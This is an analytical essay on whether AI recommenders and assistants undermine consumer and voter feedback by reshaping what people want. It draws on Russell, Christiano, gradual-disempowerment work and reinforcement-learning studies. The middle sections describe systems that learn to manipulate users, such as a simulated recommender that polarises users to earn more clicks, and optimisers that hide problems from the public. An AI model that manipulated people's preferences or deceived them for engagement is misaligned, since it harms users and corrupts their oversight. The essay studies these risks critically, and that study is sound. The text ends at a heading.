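# When AI shapes what people want: does it break the feedback from voters and consumers?

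## How do purchases and votes correct a technology?

People who did not design a technology can still correct it, mainly through market feedback and democratic feedback. Market feedback is the pressure people put on sellers by buying, refusing to buy, complaining or leaving. Democratic feedback is the pressure they put on governments through voting, protest, opinion and public debate. A car with a bad safety record loses buyers, and if buyers alone cannot fix the problem, voters can back a government that writes a safety standard. Both kinds of pressure start from people's preferences, meaning what they would choose or rank higher, as distinct from what they believe to be true. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that recommender systems, AI assistants and AI companions can change preferences, so that buyers and voters approve of outcomes they would once have refused. Judging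 that argument requires a fairly exact understanding of how purchases and votes correct a technology when the process works.

### The loop

A thermostat is a simple example of feedback. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heater on or off. The room warms or cools, and the thermostat measures again. Engineers call this a control loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people and institutions, and divides the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention.

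Feedback from buyers and voters can be divided into four steps. People experience an outcome, judge it by what they want, and respond. The seller or government then adjusts, which produces a new outcome for people to experience.

Suppose a bakery switches to a cheaper flour that leaves its bread stale by evening. Some customers start buying elsewhere, and the baker sees sales fall and either goes back to the old flour or goes out of business. Similarly, suppose a town council cancels the evening buses to save money. Residents who need to get home from a late shift write to the council, attend its meetings, and vote at the next election for a candidate who promises to bring the buses back. The customers and residents only have to tell a result they like from one they dislike, without needing to understand milling or timetables, and somebody with the power to change things has to have a reason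 to care.

The two kinds of response are usually called exit and voice, after the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving, as when a customer goes to another bakery or a resident moves to another town. Voice means telling the people in charge what should change and trying to persuade them. Exit spares the person who leaves, and it can also push those who remain to improve, because it signals dissatisfaction. Voice is often harder and more stressful, as Tufts University notes in its summary of the book.

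Voice also carries more information than exit. A baker who loses thirty customers does not know whether the flour, the price or the new shop across the road drove them away, but one angry customer can explain the reason. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, which applies Hirschman's scheme to the study of policy, draws this contrast and adds that when customers use voice, a firm cannot simply shed the most demanding ones. In practice people mix the two. They complain before they leave, and a voter who switches to a rival party is arguably using both at once.

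### Consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that consumers have the final say over what an economy produces, through what they buy and decline to buy. According to Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, economists usually trace the term to William Harold Hutt's 1936 book *Economists and the Public*. The comparison with voting is older, and Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, traces it to the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that in the market "every penny gives a right of vote". Ludwig von Mises explained that producers have to follow consumers' demands because production that stops meeting them stops making a profit. Lionel Robbins, at the London School of Economics, likened market bidding to "a continuous election with proportional representation". Markets do have this advantage over most ballots, since a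 minority that likes rye bread can have it without winning a majority. The obvious flaw in the comparison is that some people have much more money to spend than others. Hutt knew this, and set it aside as a complication when he put the case to Robbins in 1932.

*Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that writers use the term both as a description of how economies run and as a norm for judging them. Hutt meant the norm. As Persky observes, he gave only passing attention to whether consumers end up better off. He cared mostly about power, meaning who should direct production in a free society. A norm of this kind takes people's wants as given. Hutt conceded that other people shape a person's tastes, deliberately or incidentally, but he held that economists had no standing to judge the resulting tastes. How far this shaping undermines consumer sovereignty is an old dispute.

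In the bakery, preferences come in when a customer compares the bread she is eating with the bread she wants. The baker never observes that comparison, so he infers her preferences from what she buys. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls revealed preference a partial model, because people choose with limited time and knowledge, so their choices do not match their wants exactly. If asked directly, people may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them.

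### Electoral accountability

The political counterpart is electoral accountability. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, gives two conditions for one person, A, to be accountable to another, B. The first is that people understand A to have a duty to act in some way on B's behalf. The second is that formal or informal rules give B the power to reward or punish A for what A does. Elections give voters a blunt form of that power. Citizens in a representative democracy cannot give their government legally binding instructions, but every few years they can decline to renew its term.

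Manin, Przeworski and Stokes describe an idealised version of the whole process in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*. Citizens have interests and values, by which they rank states of the world. They combine these with beliefs about what each policy would bring about to form preferences over policies. For example, a resident wants to get home safely at night (a value), thinks evening buses would achieve this better than brighter street lamps (a belief), and so favours the buses. Citizens signal these policy preferences in elections, polls and protests. Politicians then adopt policies, which lead to outcomes that also depend a good deal on conditions outside anyone's control. At the end of the term, voters judge the outcomes by their interests and values, and keep the government or remove it.

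Manin and his co-authors distinguish responsiveness from accountability, two virtues that people often conflate. A government is responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer. It is accountable if citizens can tell governments that serve them from governments that don't, and can keep or dismiss them accordingly. When governments are competent and voters are rational and know everything they need to know, the two produce the same result, because the government either carries out the voters' instructions or anticipates their verdict. Voters' values therefore enter this feedback loop twice, in the signal before a policy and in the verdict after it. The verdict is a useful check on a government that misjudged the signal, but not on a shift in the values themselves, because both the signal and the verdict shift with them.

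Real elections fall well short of this scheme. *Linkages of Electoral Accountability* reviews the empirical work, where findings range from strong support for the theory to negative results. It concludes that the positive findings are weaker than they look once one examines each causal link between voters and policy separately. Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014) gives a British example. Labour lost ninety seats and power in 2010, after which unemployment stayed at or above its 2010 level for three of the next four years. It fell clearly only between August 2013 and August 2014, from 2.49 million to 1.97 million. The article's wider comparison, between countries and within them over time, gave little support to the idea that punishing a government improves the national economy.

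Unemployment is a harsh test, since so much of it depends on the noise that Manin and his co-authors mention, and a council has far more control over its buses than a government has over a recession. Still, anyone who claims that AI damages democratic feedback has to compare it with the patchy feedback that this evidence shows voters had before, rather than with the textbook loop.

### Three ways the loop can fail

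Sometimes people know what they want, and know that they are not getting it, but lack the power to respond. When only one bakery is within reach, or a council seat goes uncontested year after year, neither leaving (exit) nor complaining (voice) may have any effect. The Tufts summary of Hirschman calls the lack of both options a sign of oppression.

In other cases people have the power to reward or punish but act on false beliefs. For example, a loaf labelled wholemeal might be made with white flour, or a council might announce that almost nobody rode the evening buses when they were full. Customers and voters then reward what they would punish if they knew the facts.

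The loop can also fail, or at least stop doing what people expected of it, when the standards people judge by change. Suppose the bakery makes its bread a little sweeter each year, until its customers find the original loaf sour and dry. They can still shop elsewhere and read the ingredients, but they buy more than ever. Or suppose the town goes without evening buses for so long that residents buy cars, rearrange their lives around them and lose interest in buses, and the council that made the cut comfortably wins re-election. These customers and voters are making no mistake by their current standards, but they are rewarding changes they would have rejected by the standards they held ten years earlier.

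Franklin and colleagues take from psychology a distinction between mental states about what the world is like and those about what it ought to be like. A false belief is of the first kind, and a moved standard is a change in the second. A rough way to tell them apart is to supply the missing facts and see whether the choice changes. A customer who wanted wholemeal puts the loaf back when she learns what is in it, but one who has come to like sweet bread buys it anyway. Real cases are harder to sort, since people often come to want a thing partly because of what someone told them about it, and policy preferences, as Manin and his co-authors use the term, already include beliefs. A resident who stops supporting the buses may have new values, or may only have heard that the money now pays for a clinic.

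In the thermostat, a jammed switch corresponds to lack of power, a faulty sensor to false belief, and someone turning the dial to a moved standard. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list the inability to set or re-set goals as a way to lose control that is separate from breakdowns of the control loop. A moved standard is not quite the same, because a person whose tastes have shifted may still be perfectly able to choose goals. But the same reason for separating it applies, since every part of a loop can work well while the loop steers towards a setting that nobody would have picked at the start.

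The argument about AI and feedback concerns this last kind of failure, which is hard to study. Powerless people tend to complain, and people with false beliefs can in principle find out the truth, but people whose standards have moved seem satisfied. Rising sales look the same whether the bread got better or customers' tastes changed. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without normative assumptions, an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. So evidence of a preference shift (a change in what a person wants that comes from using or meeting a system) has to come from somewhere other than purchases and votes. A shift also need not be a failure, as when someone learns to like olives.

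### Recommenders, assistants and companions

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as videos, posts, songs or products, usually by predicting how the user will respond. The predictions draw on the past behaviour of the user and of people with similar habits. Franklin and colleagues report that developers have widely dropped users' ratings from these systems because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. In Hirschman's terms, this leaves users with a good deal of exit but not much voice.

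An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose conversational program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks on request. It runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust, often towards answers that human raters prefer. An AI companion, such as Replika, is a conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Assistants and companions differ more in how people use them than in their technology, since some people confide in a general assistant much as others do in a companion.

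Engagement means measurable use, such as clicks, minutes watched, messages sent and return visits. Companies track it because it is easy to record and tends to correlate with revenue. Franklin and colleagues describe commercial recommenders as aimed at getting people to click, buy or stay longer. Engagement is some evidence that people like a product, but not proof, because people can watch videos until two in the morning and regret it.

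Reinforcement learning is one common method for adjusting a system towards such a measure. The system produces an output, a program or a person scores it with a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system's internal settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These steps repeat, often millions of times. Developers choose what the reward counts, and it involves no pleasure or understanding of what the number stands for. If they choose minutes watched, training strengthens whatever lengthens viewing. Matching the viewer's existing tastes more closely will lengthen viewing, and changing those tastes might too.

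## How is AI supposed to break that correction?

The argument that AI breaks market and democratic feedback generalises from feeds that change their viewers' tastes, whether or not anyone planned it. Different writers supply different parts of it, and in order the parts make four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and governments follow the preferences that people express by buying, clicking, voting and speaking.
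2. AI systems influence those preferences.
3. The influence favours outcomes that suit the system's operator, or that help the system spread.
4. People would have rejected those outcomes without the influence.
5. So people's approval stops being evidence that things are going well.

When AI shapes what people want, things might still be going well, but nobody could learn that from full shops and re-elected governments. A system with only a little influence over people weakens this evidence only a little.

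The argument depends heavily on AI's influence favouring somebody. If AI systems randomly nudged some customers towards rye bread and others towards white, sales would become a less reliable guide to what people had originally wanted, but no baker could count on gaining from it. The claim that people would otherwise have rejected the outcome is harder to test, because nobody can observe the same society without AI. That claim is also true of harmless changes, such as a newly acquired taste for olives, so the argument needs another reason to distrust the change.

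### An example with numbers

This example uses invented numbers only to show how the premises fit together. Suppose the mix of videos in a feed is placed on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the mix users would want if the feed had no influence on them and 100 is the mix that earns the operator the most. Let x be the feed's position on this scale and p the position users currently want.

Each year the operator moves the feed 30% of the way towards what users want, because unhappy users leave, and 10% of the way towards 100. Users' wants move 30% of the way towards the feed, because people get used to things, and 10% of the way back towards 0, because of friends, old habits and the rest of their lives. In symbols:

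$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3(p_t - x_t) + 0.1(100 - x_t)$$

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.3(x_t - p_t) + 0.1(0 - p_t)$$

The feed (x) and users' wants (p) both start at 0. Users' wants stop changing when the two pulls on them balance, at 0.3(x − p) = 0.1p, or p = 0.75x. The feed stops changing when 0.3(x − p) = 0.1(100 − x). Solving both equations gives x ≈ 57 and p ≈ 43. If the feed had no influence on wants, p would stay at 0 and the feed would settle at x = 25.

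Now treat the distance x − p as users' dissatisfaction. It is 25 when the feed has no influence on wants, and 14 when it does. Users are more content with a feed that has moved more than twice as far from what they originally wanted, and an operator that surveyed them would conclude that the feed with influence was the better product. Stronger influence makes the mismatch worse:

| How far wants move towards the feed each year | Feed settles at (x) | Wants settle at (p) | Dissatisfaction (x − p) |
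|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 57 | 43 | 14 |
| 90% | 77 | 69 | 8 |

With 30% influence, dissatisfaction reaches 13.9 after three years, when the feed has only just passed 20, and then barely rises. The feed keeps rising for decades and passes 50 in the nineteenth year. Anyone watching complaints would have seen them climb briefly and level off, and might reasonably have thought the problem was under control.

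Influence alone does not produce this result. Suppose the operator has no target, and a passing fashion has left both the feed and users' wants at 50. The feed now just follows users, so it stops moving only where x = p. But at any such point above 0, users are still pulled back towards 0, and the feed follows them. Any lasting pull, however weak, eventually restores the original want, though this can take a long time. A pull of 10% a year takes about fifteen years to halve the shift, and a pull of 1% takes about 140.

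So the argument works only if something keeps pushing or the pull back disappears. If the pull back disappears while the operator keeps its target, both the feed and users' wants end up at 100, and dissatisfaction falls to zero.

### Users who are easier to predict

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes one source of a lasting push in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown to them. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable than by just learning what each user likes, because it is easier to show predictable users things they will click on. He thinks people with more extreme political views are more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeats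 the claim about predictability in a chapter called *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

This claim is about changed wants rather than false beliefs. The operator does not need to care about politics, since any preference will do if it is stable and easy to satisfy. In slides on AI safety, Franklin (2022) describes a simpler way this can happen. Recommenders tend to offer a narrow selection of popular items, so people's tastes become more alike and easier to predict. This benefits the system's owner, though often nobody intended it.

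A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes Russell's passage and accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but gives reasons to doubt that current systems do. It argues that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with random variation and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changed preferences from new information. A user who discovers a YouTube channel may watch its next ten videos, and so become more predictable, without any change in what they want.

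One answer to the post points out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The method suggests some planning beyond the next click, which a system would need to gain from changing its users. But Facebook's paper did not give enough detail to show whether a method without such planning would have done just as well. Russell's claim therefore plausibly describes an incentive, which researchers can examine with formal models. The book goes far beyond that claim when it links the incentive to the rise of fascism.

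### Alignment that runs in a circle

Russell focuses on how AI shifts what people want. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worries about losing what corrects such shifts. Aligning an AI system means making it act in accordance with human values and preferences. Wihbey observes that this assumes people get their values at least partly from somewhere other than AI. He calls such values "organic", meaning that machines have not substantially shaped the thinking behind them. If AI forms the values to which developers then align it, the process becomes circular, which he describes as "AI aligning with itself". He calls this pseudo-alignment, in which the system matches its users perfectly but the match means very little.

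He makes the same point about mechanism design, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into a joint decision. A town could adopt an excellent voting rule, but the results would mean little if AI had largely produced the residents' preferences.

His example is a region of the United States that has lost its newspapers. Entrepreneurs set up an AI news outlet to cover the state capitol and dozens of surrounding towns. The system learns from every old story about the region, searches the web for reports of meetings and police activity, and emails people for comments. Its news is fairly reliable, if a bit dull, and it tries to quote groups that the press usually neglects. But it also decides what counts as news. Residents adjust their preferences and decisions in response to what they read, and the system then reports on those residents. After a while it becomes hard to find out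 what they would have cared about without it.

In this story, AI changes what people want, or at least what they pay attention to, without anyone lying to them. Human editors have always chosen the news too, and a town with a single newspaper must have gone through a similar circle. Wihbey mentions the biases of human journalists but sets them aside because his question is about machines. That seems too quick, because if the circle is the problem, he needs to explain why it is worse with a model than with an editor.

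Circularity also comes in degrees, as Wihbey's word "substantially" implies. In the invented feed, a pull of only 10% a year towards 0 keeps users' wants at 43 instead of 100. The practical effect depends on how much of what people want still comes from elsewhere, which a logical argument cannot establish.

Wihbey also warns that AI may hold people to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown, because models learn from records of the past. He calls this epistemic anachronism. Citizens often know things they have never put into words, or hide an opinion until they see that others share it, and neither shows up in training data. A system that kept steering public debate back to familiar positions could stop a new demand from forming. Voters would then accept something they would otherwise have come to reject, which would spoil the feedback just as much as when AI gives them a new taste.

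### Culture that people no longer carry

The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI takeover. On this view, neither an operator nor a target is strictly necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems currently serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly.

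Most of the paper is about losing that dependence. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Citizens could lose power this way even if their wants had not changed.

Kulveit and colleagues make a different argument about culture, in which they include beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat ideas and customs as variants that compete and spread, a bit like organisms. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they benefit the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses or by coercion. Until now both kinds have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A custom that badly damaged its community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become.

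AI might remove the limit by changing what spreads. Once AI systems write, select and pass on stories and arguments, a version can spread because machines handle it easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies.

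Another concern is that AI systems, which can test far more variants than people can, may find what captures attention before a society has built up resistance. Kulveit and colleagues call this resistance "cultural antibodies" and note how slowly and painfully people became wary of spam and social media addiction. The new risks they list include deceptions, such as deepfakes and clever propaganda bots, as well as things that influence what people want, such as enchanting digital romantic partners. Since public opinion affects votes and cultural values affect purchases, a change in culture would affect feedback from both voters and consumers.

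In a footnote, they concede that culture forms people's preferences as well as reflecting them, and that many earlier societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They answer that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it differs from the standard they use elsewhere in the paper, where a social system is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. By that definition, a culture could improve the economy's alignment by teaching people to want whatever the economy already made. To explain what would be wrong with that, they would need an account of welfare that does not rest on people's current wants, and they do not offer one.

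They run into the same difficulty when they discuss remedies. They say it is unclear whether a direct democracy would satisfy citizens' preferences any better in the long term, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. Giving citizens more votes is an obvious response if they have lost power, but if their wants have changed, it passes that change on to the government faster. They also note that regulating culture instead would only shift the burden onto the state.

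David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that much of this is still vague. He said that claims about people losing the ability to pursue their own interests are very hard to make measurable, because one has to define what it means for a group to want something and then reason about what would have happened otherwise.

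### Persuading Bob

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compares persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and use it to find what would lead him to vote for Alice. Helping Bob is harder because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good, so trial and error cannot be used. Christiano expects machine learning to widen persuasion's existing advantage, since computers can try huge numbers of strategies for any goal that is easy to measure.

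He then describes where this might lead. Companies treat profit as the measure of what they do for consumers, and end up manipulating consumers to increase it. Police forces try to reduce complaints and make the public feel safe, and end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Governments design legislation to seem helpful, and eventually achieve this by making people less able to see the problems it was meant to solve.

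Most of this is deception. The citizens still want safe streets, and they would be furious if they saw the real crime figures. In terms of the invented feed, x and p are far apart but people misjudge where x is, so accurate information would restore the feedback, at least if they also had the power to respond. Bob's case is less clear. He might switch to Alice because he now believes something new about her or because he now cares about something new, and a persuader who only wants votes has no reason to prefer one over the other. Christiano imagines governments constructing narratives about where the world is going and what is important, so changed wants are part of his story, though not its main subject.

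The essay describes what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators intend. In the discussion below it, Christiano says his median expectation is that people will succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Does society push back?

Christiano allows that people would resist for a while by recognising the problems, improving the measurements and restricting abuses. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Christiano had underestimated this resistance. Ngo argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people tend to stop the uses that turn out badly. He pointed to Google, which optimises its search engine mainly for things it can easily measure, yet still gives people much better access to information than they had before. On legislators who optimise too hard for re-election, he said he would be happy if voters scrutinised laws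 at all. He also expected more support than ever for preventing a slow catastrophe, because it would be more harmful than anything so far, and added that governments can punish even the largest companies.

Christiano replied that his point was about relative influence, and that he had not claimed the harms of AI would outweigh its benefits. He argued that human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers society. AI adds other kinds of steering, towards goals that may not be human ones, and these can also use whatever makes people better at pursuing their goals. Organisations with easily measured goals also tend to outgrow the rest. People might keep working on the problem and still not solve it in time, especially if technological change speeds up a great deal.

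The invented feed can illustrate both positions. Suppose society pushes back and users' hold over the feed doubles, so that each year the feed moves 60% of the way towards what they want instead of 30%. It then settles at 40 instead of 57. But if the operator's pull also doubles, from 10% to 20%, the feed settles at 57 again.

In the same exchange, Christiano took a milder view of today's recommenders than Russell's. He did not think Facebook's news feed steers the world towards polarisation in any meaningful sense, any more than a toaster steers it towards more toast. In his view, polarisation would be a side effect, with no reason to grow as the system got better at its task. He thought A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on its users and keeps the one that scores higher, comes closer to real steering.

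The historical record supports Ngo, and Christiano gives a reason why it might not carry over to AI, but no evidence yet that it won't. They were arguing mostly about deception and badly chosen measurements, though. Ngo's expectation that people will stop harmful uses may not hold when wants change, because people stop only what they regard as harmful. He pointed out that plenty of people avoid heroin because everyone knows how addictive it is. They know this because they can see what it does to others before they try it. If nearly everyone's wants shifted together over twenty years, few people would be left unchanged to see it happen.

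## Do recommender systems gain by changing what users want?

In theory, a recommender system rewarded for every click over the coming months could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes than by serving the ones they already have. Researchers have trained small systems that do this to simulated users. Field experiments show that real feeds change what people see and sometimes shift their political attitudes. It is much less clear whether real feeds also change what people want and get more engagement as a result.

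### Why a longer horizon changes the incentive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 40% of the cooking videos in her feed and 20% of the celebrity gossip videos. Her interest in cooking is steady, but each gossip video she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to a limit of 70%.

A system that maximises only the next click shows her a cooking video, because she is 40% likely to click on it and only 20% likely to click on gossip. It makes the same choice every time, so her interest in gossip never grows. A system that maximises clicks over the next 30 videos shows her gossip instead. Thirty cooking videos bring 12 clicks on average, while thirty gossip videos bring about 18, with about 4 from the first ten and 14 from the other twenty. The totals are equal after nine videos, so gossip brings more clicks only if the system counts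 at least ten videos ahead.

Researchers in reinforcement learning write this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- The state, s, is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a feed, it includes the record of past recommendations and clicks, and also the user's current preferences, which the system cannot observe directly.
- The action, a, is the item or set of items that the system recommends.
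- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It covers both whether the user clicks and how the item changes her tastes.
- The reward, R, might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

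$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0, only the next click counts, but as γ approaches 1, a much later click counts almost as much as one now. If the feed in the example runs indefinitely, the weighted average for cooking is 0.4 clicks per video, and for gossip it is 0.2 + 0.05(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰). Gossip has the higher average once γ is above about 0.82. The reward for a click is 1 whether the user already had the taste or acquired it from the feed.

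The incentive to change users' tastes exists only if recommendations do change them and the changed users bring in more than before. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why changed users might bring in more. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with lukewarm ones. Russell suggests a third reason, that predictable users are easier to serve.

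A system that maximises only the next click won't take a loss now to make a user more profitable later, but it can still change what she wants. If she had started at 45% for gossip, it would have shown her gossip from the first video and taken her to 70% without any planning. Companies can also reintroduce the long horizon through testing. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms run A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best keep users coming back. If one next-click system happens to shift tastes profitably, it will do better in a long enough test.

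### User tampering

A recommender system can learn to change users' preferences without representing those preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat a user's interests as a hidden variable that recommendations can affect and that influences later clicks. The system only has to learn that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

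They call it user tampering when a system can raise its expected reward through this hidden variable. A system that could learn to tamper may never do it, so they add a test for whether it has. The test compares the policy the system learned with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in any state, the system is exploiting user tampering.

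Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of articles, one each from the left, centre and right. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance each for centre and right-wing articles. Whenever the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The system makes 30 recommendations to each user, with γ at 0.999. They trained it by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and then ran 10,000 trials per user.

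With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of each run learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half these users had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not change the centrist user's preferences, so it showed articles that matched them. The same pattern appeared with users who were not part of the system's training.

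A much cruder rule earned similar rewards, however. It recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative policy when a gentler one would have done about as well. But the comparison also suggests that deliberate tampering gained little, even in a world built to reward it. (The crude rule did polarise users somewhat by accident, since some of its random articles came from the opposing side.)

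The assumption that users react against opposing articles is also open to doubt. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Levy, in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side became slightly less polarised. If real users respond like Levy's participants, this strategy would fail, though a system might find another one.

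### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues try to predict preference shifts before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, then simulate how those users' preferences would change under a different system. To do this, they have to assume how choices follow from preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

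Even if we can predict how a system will shift users' preferences, we still have to judge whether the shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few shifts they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", rather than defining bad ones. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate by how preferences would change if the feed were random. They then ask how much users with the preferences from a safe shift would have valued the items that the system led people to choose. If that value is far below the value under users' current preferences, the system deserves a closer look.

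The test used simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Some preferences also make these users' choices less random, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The scores below are totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
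| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long run on all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement does best when judged by the preferences users end up with, beating the short-term system by about 31%, but its choices have almost no value when judged by the preferences users started with. A company that compared the three systems on current engagement would pick the long-run system, just as the operator of the invented feed would have picked the feed that shifted its users' wants. Including the safe shifts in training lowers engagement somewhat but keeps users' preferences much closer to where they started.

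Those figures come from training with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained on their learned model instead, the penalised system still scored far higher on the three values combined, at 15.52 against 3.36. This is encouraging for the method, but they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change what users want, and they caution that this may not hold in real settings. A random feed is also an odd proxy for how preferences would change naturally, since somebody still decided which videos are in the pool.

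An operator could also reward a system directly for moving opinions. Sparr (2022) explores this with simulated users in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, and states that the thesis does not aim to prove that anyone is doing it.

### What real feeds show people

Kasirzadeh and Evans report that platforms such as Facebook have begun to build reinforcement learning into their recommenders. But many feeds may still work mostly by predicting users' near-term responses. In April 2023, according to Milli and colleagues, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by the predicted chance of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. If such a feed changes its users, the change could easily be a side effect that brings no long-run payoff.

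People often conflate three claims about feeds: that they change what users see, that they change users' attitudes, and that they change what users want. The evidence for the first is very strong. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily active accounts on the old feed, which shows the newest posts first from accounts the user follows. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group for comparison and found that ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

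*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tilt in the United States in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the platform. Posts in the algorithmic feed were about 20% more likely to be conservative and 3% more likely to be liberal than posts in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear, and posts from political activists 27% more likely.

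Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter users wanted the tweets that the ranking algorithm showed them. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each of 806 users' algorithmic feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users about each tweet. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. A shift of 0.1 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

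Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 SD, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a misleading measure of what people said they wanted, at least for political tweets. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side.

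*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) takes the idea further by interviewing people about what they want to see and building feeds from their answers. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. They could still say what they wanted and recognise it when they got it, and feedback depends on both.

### What real feeds do to attitudes

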